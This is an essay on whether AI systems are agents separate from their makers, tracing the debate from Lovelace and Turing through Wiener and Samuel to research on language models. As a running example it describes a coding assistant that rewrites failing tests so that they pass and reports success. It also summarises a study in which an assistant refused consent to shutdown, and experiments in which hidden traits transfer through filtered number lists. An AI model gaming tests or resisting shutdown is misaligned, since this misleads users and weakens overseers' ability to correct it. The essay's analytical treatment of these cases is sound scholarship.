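# Whether an AI system can be treated as an agent separate from the people who made it

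## The question and the first dispute over it

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system whose behaviour people can explain by what it represents as true and what it aims at. The makers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the people and companies that choose its design, data and training, as distinct from the people who use it. Whether an AI system can be an agent separate from its makers is an old question. Ada Lovelace touched on it in 1843, when she wrote about an unfinished mechanical computer, and two researchers disputed it in the journal *Science* in 1960 over a machine that played checkers. The question now has practical consequences because companies give AI systems long tasks with little supervision, and the systems sometimes do things that nobody asked for. People who deal with the results need to know whether to look for the explanation in the system or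 in the company that made it.

### How makers build a current system

Current chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models. Each model is a neural network, which for present purposes is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The makers choose the network's layout and usually start it with random weights, so an untrained network produces gibberish.

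In pre-training, the first stage, a training program has the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human writing. After each batch of predictions, the program calculates which small change to each weight would have made the correct pieces more probable, and makes that change. Nobody enters grammar rules or facts by hand. Training tends to keep arrangements of the weights that help with prediction.

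After pre-training, a model can continue almost any document but may not answer questions helpfully, so its makers train it further on human judgements. People write sample answers for it to imitate, or they compare two of its answers and mark the better one. A second network learns from many such comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions serve as a score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and an automatic procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. For programming tasks, the score can also come from automatic tests that run the code and report a pass or a fail. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely.

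Finally, the makers connect the model to tools and memory. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task ends. Notes saved in a file can carry over to the next session. The weights normally stay fixed throughout.

The makers choose the layout, the collection of text, the scoring rule, the tools, and when to stop training, but they cannot choose the weights one by one, because nobody knows which of the billions of numbers to change to get a given habit of speech. They are somewhat like a dog breeder who keeps the fastest animal in every litter. The breeder selects for speed but also gets whatever traits go with speed in that line, such as a nervous temper, without choosing them. The training text falls in between, since the makers choose and filter the collection, but strangers wrote it and the makers have read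 almost none of it.

Suppose a user gives a coding assistant a faulty program that fails three of its forty tests, and tells it to make the tests pass. The assistant rewrites the three failing tests to expect the faulty output, then reports that all forty now pass. The user wanted a working program, and the makers wanted the user to be satisfied. None of the makers wrote a line telling the assistant to edit tests. Still, the report is true, and the assistant has literally followed the instruction.

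### Lovelace's remark and the reply to it

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant that a person knows every operation the Engine carries out, but not necessarily the result. In the same notes, she points out that nobody need have solved a formula beforehand, provided that somebody knows the series of operations to go through.

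Turing (1950) responded to the remark in the paper that proposed the imitation game, his test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. One version of the objection holds that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He attributed the objection to the false assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind immediately has all its consequences in mind too.

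That is true, but whether a machine surprises someone depends on what that person knows. Replying to a different objection elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Yet he had set the program up himself and presumably knew how it worked. A program can be unpredictable to everyone except its author, so unpredictability alone does not make a machine separate from its maker.

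Turing's remarks on learning are a stronger objection to Lovelace's position. He suggested writing a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments, instead of writing an adult mind. A reward makes the behaviour just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment makes it less likely. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. Many behaviours may do so, and the teacher does not choose among them. He will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

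At that point Lovelace's condition, that we *know how* to order the performance, no longer holds, because the makers of a language model know how to order its training but don't know the series of operations that training produces. Turing also noted that when a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them given. A pupil who receives a "pass" on forty tests learns almost nothing from those marks about how the teacher wanted him to pass.

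Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had not ruled out machines that learn. The machine she was writing about gave her no reason to expect them.

### The exchange of 1960

Ten years later, in May 1960, Norbert Wiener attacked the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". A learning machine existed by then, and his main evidence was how it played checkers.

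The simplest game-playing program of the period gave each possible move a score. In its plainest form the sum is

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each *f* measures some feature of the resulting position, such as the balance of pieces or their freedom to move, and each *w* says how much that feature counts. If the programmer fixes the *w*'s, the machine plays rigidly and an opponent can learn to trick it. Wiener describes the next step: the machine stops playing from time to time, goes through the record of past games, and works out which weighting would have gone best with the games that ended in wins. Then it plays on with the new weighting.

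Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written such a program. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, listed what he had supplied: the rules, "a sense of direction", and a list of features that he believed to be incomplete and partly redundant. He did not supply the weights. He did not even say whether a given feature was good or bad for the player. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. (Wiener's figure is 10 to 20 hours; nothing in the dispute hangs on the difference.)

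Wiener concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of the man who made them, and that they show originality both in tactics and in the weighting of their strategy. He also acknowledged that their stock of features was rigid and that they played the endgame clumsily, because they used one strategy throughout and a nearly empty board calls for another. The machine therefore beat its programmer while working within his design, and it played badly where that design was wrong.

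Samuel's program also did not need to be very strong to beat him. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reexamines a game between the program and a human player named Nealey, and finds that a move praised in the commentary as a masterstroke was a blunder that would have let Nealey draw.

The other half of Wiener's case was that automatic programming leaves the designer without a working understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, and that the machine is so fast that criticism may arrive long after it could help. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles he could not sell before he learns he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine trained on war games whose scoring rules do not match what the country wants, and which wins "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. The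 test-editing assistant also satisfies a scoring rule without achieving what people wanted, though the stakes are far lower.

In both examples, though, the purpose that does the harm came from people. Wiener comes closest to giving the machine a purpose of its own when he compares it to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master. He reasons that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The argument is weak because the slave, unlike the checkers program, arrived with desires that no owner gave him.

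Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the phrase "Wiener to the contrary", which the abridgement omits. Samuel adds that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer set.

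Samuel's reply has some force, coming from the man whose program was Wiener's best example. Samuel wanted the program to win, and he wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights. If the program came to give mobility more weight, it did so because mobility had accompanied winning. But the reply is so broad that it is very hard to refute. Samuel plainly did not intend the program's blunder against Nealey, and there is no sign that anything had broken. Turing had already distinguished errors of functioning, where the equipment fails, from errors of conclusion, where it works as designed and produces something false. Samuel's exception for malfunctions covers only errors of functioning, so he would have to call the blunder a consequence of his rules. It was, but if that makes it "derived from the programmer's intentions", then the phrase covers every output of every program, including moves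 that defeat those intentions.

Samuel concluded that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. A reader who thinks that brains are physical systems, shaped by genes and upbringing, will not be much troubled by the second option and may not agree that it makes the will an illusion. Today's systems also raise a difficulty that Samuel had no reason to consider. He could say that whatever was in the checkers program came from him or from play under his rules, but most of what goes into a language model comes from people who never met its makers, so "put in" no longer implies "put in by the programmer".

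Others, including the statistician I. J. Good, already doubted that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Good (1962) remarked that this saying had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems. Samuel had not changed his mind more than twenty years after the exchange. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession". He preferred what Wiener had written in 1952, that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity and not from an "independent will", and he thought that conclusion was still valid.

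### Four meanings of "separate"

Wiener's evidence shows that a designer can lose the ability to follow and control what a machine does. Samuel denied that the machine had a will. Both men can be right about the same checkers program, because "separate from its makers" can mean at least four things.

A system is separate in origin to the extent that its behaviour comes from something other than its makers' decisions. The source may be other people, so a habit that did not come from the makers may not have begun in the system either. It is separate in explanation if the best account of its behaviour refers to its own states rather than to what its makers had in mind. It is separate in goals if the aims it pursues are its own, though philosophers dispute whether an aim that someone else installed can ever be the system's own. It is separate in responsibility if someone or something besides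 the makers has to answer for what it does.

A six-year-old girl is hardly separate from her parents in origin, since they supplied her genes, much of her language and most of her early experience. But what she wants and whether she thinks anyone is looking predict whether she will take the last biscuit far better than what her parents want. Her goals are mostly her own by any ordinary standard, including some that her parents instilled on purpose. Yet if she breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour goes to her parents. If she broke one twenty years later, the neighbour would go to her, although her origin would be the same. An employee clearly has a mind and purposes of his own, but his employer may still have to pay for damage he does at work.

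So an answer in one sense does not carry over to the others. Taddeo and Floridi (2018), who trace the ethical debate on AI as a new form of agency to Wiener and Samuel, show how far responsibility can be separated from the other senses. Because the effects of AI often result from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware, they favour a model that spreads moral responsibility among designers, regulators and users, regardless of what any of them intended. One could apply that model to the test-editing assistant without knowing whether the assistant has goals. Wiener blamed people even when he was most alarmed. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he attributed the danger of computers getting the upper hand to "intellectual laziness".

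None of the four senses settles whether an AI system is conscious, meaning whether it feels anything at all. People can trace where the assistant's edit came from, predict the next one and decide who pays for the damage without knowing whether the assistant experiences anything. Turing treated the question of thinking the same way. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but doubted that anyone needed to solve the mystery before asking what machines could do.

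## Tracing what a system does to human data and design

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that a large model is human material rearranged. It compares language models to writing, print and Internet search, which let people use what others have found out, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense and reorganise such information. The price of wheat, for example, sums up what thousands of farmers, millers and shippers know about harvests and demand. The price leaves out nearly all the detail, but a baker can still act on it. On this view, language models do something similar with written culture.

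Farrell and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. In their view, that person is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. They argue that the chatbot seems like somebody because people find large social mechanisms hard to think about and tend to turn them into characters, and they call chatbots the successors of earlier characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

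They accept that models reorganise information "in novel ways" rather than only copying it, and that models might change society as much as print did. They also accept that an artificial agent is possible in principle, since human brains already do what an agent does. But they deny that today's large models are agents, or that adding data and computing power will produce one. An agent, in their sense, perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the denial in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

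The human origin of the material does little to support that denial, since people also get their language and most of their beliefs from other people. Whether a system can revise its beliefs is a question about that system, and the answer may change as makers build new ones. Farrell and colleagues write that large models "simply sample and generate text and images". That description fits a model that has only been pre-trained better than one also trained on whether its code passed tests. They do mention newer reasoning models, mainly to observe that these still regularly begin from a dialogue with a human user, but most employees' work also begins from a dialogue with another person.

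If their view is right, the cover letter comes far more from strangers than from the company that trained the model. The model's origins would then be partly separate from its makers, but the model would not be an agent.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches word sequences together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Such a system could still produce a sentence nobody had ever written. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors of recorded human behaviour. A face in a mirror isn't a second face, and she worries that people who rely on such reflections will repeat their past. A mirror may distort, but it shows only what is in front of it. If the comparison holds, it should be possible to trace an output back to the human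 behaviour it reflects.

### Tracing an answer to documents

The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. That takes a full training run for every document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. For an answer and a document *z*, the estimate is

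influence of *z* = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the model's error in predicting the document, and f for the logarithm of the answer's probability. The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the document would move each weight. H is a table of how the average error over all the training text curves as the weights change, so it measures how sharply that error would rise if the weights moved in a given direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the error would rise sharply. The first term converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in f. The product estimates how much f would change if the document counted slightly more in training.

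For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have 52 billion rows and as many columns, which nobody can compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a fast approximation to study models of that size. In one answer they studied, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and explained that it enjoyed living and learning. In the largest model, the most influential passage for that answer was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010* in which the crew of a spaceship prepare to leave the computer HAL behind. Another influential passage was about a man close to death in a desert. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

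Grosse and colleagues concluded that this kind of role-playing comes from imitating similar examples in the training text rather than from sophisticated planning, which is good evidence for the cultural view. But no single story produced the refusal. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. No passage reached 1 for any of the eight answers whose scores they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. The rest was spread thinly over a great many passages.

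This evidence does not cover further training on human judgements, which is where the makers' wishes enter most directly. The assistant that refused had gone through such training, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influence for models that had only been pre-trained and were smaller than the assistant's. They could show where a refusal like this might have come from, but not whether the people rating the assistant's answers had encouraged it.

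The scores themselves may also be wrong. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform poorly on various tasks and suggests that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate calculation. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked the scores more directly by retraining small models. They picked a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model with the sentences that contained it and one without. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, those sentences were presumably responsible, and a good method ought to give them the highest scores.

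The top-scoring sentences often didn't contain the pattern or fact being traced. For patterns like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 percent at best in the largest model, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35 percent. Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" probably helps a model with "himself". But a person looking for the source of a particular fact would mostly have found sentences about related things, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France.

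Sindlinger and colleagues took facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia and removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Across all the facts that Wikipedia supported, the share that the model got right fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. This is partly because the test was multiple choice, and the deletions also removed wrong answers from the text. With Warsaw gone, for example, it is easier to pick Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The filters also missed some sentences. Even so, the model seems to have picked many right answers without a sentence that stated them. It still learned entirely from human writing, but there may be no particular document that those answers came from.

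In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on invented encyclopedia articles so that the researchers would know which article held each answer, then tried to pick that article out from decoys on the same topic. Their method raised average recall, the share of correct sources that appear among the top ten candidates, from 37.3 to 52.2 percent. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes building models whose predictions pass through traceable examples, instead of searching for sources afterwards. Checking a trace by retraining still takes a lot of computation. It took about 5,700 hours of processor time in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

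Someone who only uses a commercial system can't do this kind of tracing, because it requires both the weights and the training text. Companies rarely publish the text. Suppose the makers of the test-editing assistant ran such a trace and found a hundred forum posts by programmers who got rid of a failing test by rewriting it. The trick would have come from people. To learn whether their scoring had made the behavior more common, the makers would still have to compare how often the model did it before and after reinforcement learning.

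### Systems that learned without human examples

Some systems have had no human examples to rearrange. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind gave the rules of Go but no human games. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. At each turn a search procedure looked ahead from the position, and training adjusted the program's neural network to predict both the move the search favored and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered some of the standard sequences that human players use, and came to favor others that they did not know. A similar network that the researchers trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves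 but played Go less well.

A system that only copied human play could not have done this. The human contribution was the design, for which DeepMind supplied the rules, the search procedure and the aim of winning. Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, and he could have cited all three as things people put in. But the rules of Go fit on a page, and reading them is not enough to play well.

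*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, simple parts such as molecules follow simple rules and together produce complex behaviour. Knowledge-in systems extract their structure from surroundings that are already complex. Language models clearly belong to the second group, since their surroundings are a vast body of text. AlphaGo Zero is harder to place. Training adjusted its weights, as it does a language model's, but its surroundings were an empty board, a short set of rules and its own earlier play.

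Designers influence what a system does even in a very bare setting. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small programs that had seen no human language. Each program could observe only its own state, and the pair had to coordinate using a vocabulary of seven symbols to score well. The programs learned to send messages about their own states and to detect when the message returned on an echo line differed from the one they had selected. Nobody had designed that detection, but it depended on the echo line, which the researchers had built. Wu and Xiao acknowledge in a footnote that the environment, the architecture and the reward all carry human knowledge, so they describe the exposure to human text as "minimal" instead of none.

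The Chinese company DeepSeek took an approach in between. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained language model without first showing it any worked solutions. An automatic check scored whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set layout. On the 2024 problems of a demanding American school mathematics competition, the single-attempt accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it went back over its own steps more often. It also mixed languages in the middle of an argument, which no human teacher would have rewarded.

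The starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, so its reasoning did not arise from nothing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that it sometimes corrected itself before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore probably made habits already present in human text much more frequent and effective. The gain is still hard for the cultural view to explain. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to do best in situations common in their training text. Reinforcement learning lets makers push a model beyond those situations, provided a program can check the answer. People wrote the problems and the answer key, but whether an attempt is correct depends on the mathematics, not on anyone's taste.

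### A trait passed on through numbers

In the most puzzling case, the training data seem to have nothing to do with the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. Then they trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists alone, without the instruction. When they had told the teacher to love owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

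An instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, although a reader could find nothing about owls in the lists. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher, so adjusting them to match those numbers can also shift its answers about animals. This explanation fits the original experiments, in which a student built on a different model did not pick up the trait.

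Later experiments suggest that the effect is cruder than a teacher passing its preference to a student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42 percent of answers, against 8 percent for the original model. But students of a teacher instructed to *hate* cats did so in 39 percent, so the topic had transferred without the teacher's attitude to it. The preference did transfer with the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65 percent of answers after a teacher that loved it and 3 percent after one that hated it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that in 678 of 900 cases some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase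 the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributing the effect to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of additions to a model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. In the openly available models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the surrounding text. In one test, a student model that had acquired a preference for wolves through training mentioned them in 50.4 percent of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9 percent when it had no instructions, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model.

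The objection is serious, and the two studies of cats and colours do not rule it out, because both used LoRA. But "artifact" may be too strong a word for the whole phenomenon. The original researchers found their strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues could not repeat the test on those models, because OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models for outside customers.

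When the effect does occur, a person who inspected the training data would find only numbers, even though the student's liking for owls was caused by a sentence that a researcher typed. That liking is wholly human in origin, but someone who trained a model on such lists without knowing their history could not have intended it.

### When a model does part of the design work

Human design is the only factor common to all of these cases, but people who build models now use other models for some of the work. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, help with the code for their retraining experiments. Claude mostly helped with routine parts, such as connections to existing software. The researchers themselves specified the logic of the experiments and checked everything Claude contributed.

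When an AI model writes the training code for a later one, people may still make the decisions, just as an architect who draws none of the plans may still decide what the building is for. But if people check the code less carefully, the later model's behaviour can be harder to trace to their decisions. Someone who traces a behaviour to a choice in the training code may find that the earlier model made the choice and that a person approved it along with a hundred others. The trace then leads to the people who trained the earlier model and those who wrote the text it learned from, though perhaps none of them made that particular choice.

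### What a trace cannot settle

Even a perfect trace of a system's behaviour to human data and design would not settle whether the makers' purposes explain that behaviour. A forger's handwriting lessons at school explain how he shapes the letters on a cheque, but not why he forged it. Clarke wrote HAL's farewell for readers of a novel, and presumably nobody who gathered the training text was trying to make an assistant object to being switched off. Explaining the objection by the makers' purposes would require some sign that they wanted it, or at least that their training favoured it.

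The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent must have produced any result that no person intended. AlphaGo Zero played moves that no human had taught it, and R1-Zero mixed languages without anyone wanting it to. Their makers did not choose these results. But nobody chooses the price of wheat either, and hardly anyone thinks the market has a goal, even when the price surprises every trader and ruins half of them.

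## Deciding whether a higher level explains anything by itself

A rise in the price of wheat explains why a loaf of bread costs more, even if the wheat market has no goal. The price of wheat depends on farms and grain silos, but a complete record of every one of them would not explain the cost of the loaf any better. Anyone who wants to describe an AI system as an agent has to show that its beliefs and aims explain its behavior in a similar way. If describing what the system wants adds nothing to an account of its weights and inputs, there is little point in asking whether those wants are its own.

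### How a higher level depends on a lower one

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system. An engineer can describe a chatbot in terms of electrical signals, arithmetic on its weights, or perhaps beliefs and goals. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the higher levels *supervene* on the lower ones, which means that any difference at a higher level requires some difference at a lower one. In a football league, for example, two clubs with different points must have had different results.

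The reverse does not hold, because two clubs can finish level after different seasons. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisation* when many different lower-level states amount to the same higher-level state. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s with an argument about pain. If pain were identical to some state of the human brain, an octopus could feel pain only if it had that same state, and an octopus has a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Under Gresham's law in economics, for example, bad money drives out good. People have paid each other in coins, banknotes, cheques and strings of shell beads, and no physical description covers all of these and nothing else, so a physicist could explain every payment individually without discovering the law.

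Two companies that start from different random weights can both produce assistants that rewrite failing tests. An explanation that covers both assistants can't be about one set of weights. But multiple realisation only shows that such an explanation is possible. Jaegwon Kim, the main critic of Fodor's position, pointed out that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and that someone who has tested a thousand pieces of jadeite has learned nothing about nephrite. Similarly, what psychologists have learned about wanting in people may not hold for a network that merely talks as people do.

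### Weak and strong emergence

People often say that goals or reasoning "emerge" in AI systems, but philosophers use that word for two very different things. C. D. Broad described the strong kind in 1925. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who works out the structure of ammonia but can't tell from it what ammonia smells like to a human. He thought much of chemistry was emergent too, but within a few years physicists had begun to derive chemical bonds from quantum mechanics. In 2006, David Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence.

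Mark Bedau defined weak emergence in 1997. A weakly emergent pattern follows from the parts and their surroundings, but the only way to derive it is to run the process step by step. Traffic jams and weather are plausible examples.

The case for AI agency needs only weak emergence. A chatbot's reply follows from its weights, its input and any random numbers the software uses in picking words, and an engineer who has all of these can in principle recompute the reply exactly. If agency required something that did not follow from the parts, no chatbot could be an agent. But a person's movements presumably follow from the activity of cells, none of which wants anything, and people still act for reasons. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds both that subatomic particles and their laws fully determine what his nose does, at least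 probabilistically, and that he scratched it because it itched. He sees no contradiction, only a long chain of mechanisms for scientists to work out. If Chalmers is right about consciousness, the feeling of an itch may be harder to explain this way than the scratching.

Weak emergence is also very common, so finding it in an AI system shows little. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, illustrates what else a higher level can provide. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

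The glider, an arrangement of five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can work out that a glider will be 100 cells further along at step 400. To get the same answer from the rules, which do not mention gliders, a computer with a board of 110 by 110 cells would make nearly five million updates, checking eight neighbours each time. The glider supervenes on the cells, and different cells realise it at each step.

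The shortcut fails if the glider hits something. If a square block of four live cells lies sixty cells along its path, the formula stops working at around step 240. Depending on the exact alignment, the collision may destroy both objects or leave a block in a slightly different place, and someone has to calculate the cells step by step to find out which. If the collision produces a new glider, the shortcut works again.

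By Bedau's definition, the position of a lone glider is hardly emergent, because it is easy to work out without running the process. A better example of weak emergence is the R-pentomino, another pattern of five live cells, which throws out debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The only known way to get that number is to run the pattern. So something can be weakly emergent without having a useful higher-level description, or the reverse. When the makers of an AI system are surprised by what it does and can find out only by running it, they have a reason to look for a higher-level description, but they may not find one that helps.

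### The exclusion argument

Kim had a more general objection to higher levels, which he put forward in books of 1998 and 2005. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes it as the leading objection to the view that mental causes are distinct from physical ones. In a simple form, the argument has three premises:

1. A mental property, such as the intention to raise an arm, supervenes on a physical property of the brain but is not identical to it.
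2. If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause that is sufficient for it.
3. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it causes that effect.

The state of the brain is already enough to raise the arm, so the intention does not cause the arm to go up.

The third premise, the exclusion principle, usually includes an exception for effects with two independent sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad both hit the prisoner's heart. An intention and the brain state that realises it aren't independent in this way. We can ask whether the prisoner would have died if only one soldier had fired, but it makes no sense to ask what the brain state would have done without the intention.

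The argument applies equally to the aims of AI systems and of people, so it can't show that AI systems *in particular* have no effective goals. Suppose someone says that the coding assistant rewrote the three failing tests because it aimed at a pass. Its weights and input were sufficient for every character it typed. If the aim supervenes on those, then by the exclusion principle the aim caused nothing, and "it aimed at a pass" is at best a convenient summary. The same reasoning would apply to a programmer who rewrote the tests by hand.

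### Causes that make the difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that a sufficient condition is often not the cause. In their account, a property F is the cause of G if F makes the difference to G, which requires two things:

- if F is present, G is present, in every relevantly similar situation;
- if F is absent, G is absent, in the most similar situations without F.

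Statements like these, about what would happen if something were true, are called counterfactuals. The first rules out causes that are too vague, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. The cause is that the patient took at least 150 milligrams. "More than 50" is too vague, because another patient might take 100 and stay ill, and "exactly 150" is too specific, because a patient who took 200 would also recover.

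List and Menzies apply the same test to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson card. The crimson shade was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would still have pecked if the card had been scarlet, and would not have pecked if the card had not been red. By this test, the redness caused the peck, although redness supervenes on the particular shade and the exclusion principle would rule it out as a cause.

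The other example is a real experiment, in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes the intention to reach for a target. A program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate. If a monkey's neurons had fired in a slightly different order while it had the same intention, it would presumably have reached for the same target. If it had intended to reach for a different target, it would have done so. The intention therefore meets both conditions, while the exact pattern of firing fails the second.

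Kim's principle looks different if causes are difference-makers. List and Menzies prove that, on this view, a lower-level cause sometimes excludes a higher-level one, and sometimes the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, then crimson would be the cause and red would not. Which one is excluded depends on whether the effect would survive a small change in how the higher-level property is realised. If it would, as with the pigeon that pecks at any red, the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Whether a higher level causes anything is therefore an empirical question about each system, and philosophers can't settle it for all systems at once.

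The philosopher John Campbell reached a similar view using what he calls control variables. A control variable is something that someone can change to alter an outcome systematically, as turning a thermostat's dial changes a room's temperature. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Campbell's claim that psychological states are control variables for human action and that there are none at the physical level, even though psychological states supervene on physical ones. For example, a colleague who wants a committee member to vote yes gives her a reason, and nobody could get the same result by adjusting her neurons one at a time. List asks whether the control variables for an AI system's actions are always at the level of its algorithm, or sometimes at the level of what it represents and aims at.

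Campbell's claim about the physical level is less secure than the rest. The average firing rate in Andersen's monkeys is a physical quantity that may well be a control variable for reaching. It is coarser than a single neuron's behaviour, but nobody would call it a belief. A language model might similarly have useful control variables that are coarser than single weights but have nothing to do with wanting. Engineers can read and change every number in a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, so they have a better chance of finding such variables if they exist.

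### Where the reply is open to dispute

Kim's answer was that a cause produces or generates its effect, which he considered a stronger relation than one event's depending on another. On this view, an intention could make a difference to whether an arm goes up even though only the neurons produce the movement. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes contraceptive pills produces his own failure to get pregnant. Kim may still be right that such a relation exists, but a user whose tests have been rewritten mostly wants to know what would have kept them intact, and for that it is enough to know what makes the difference.

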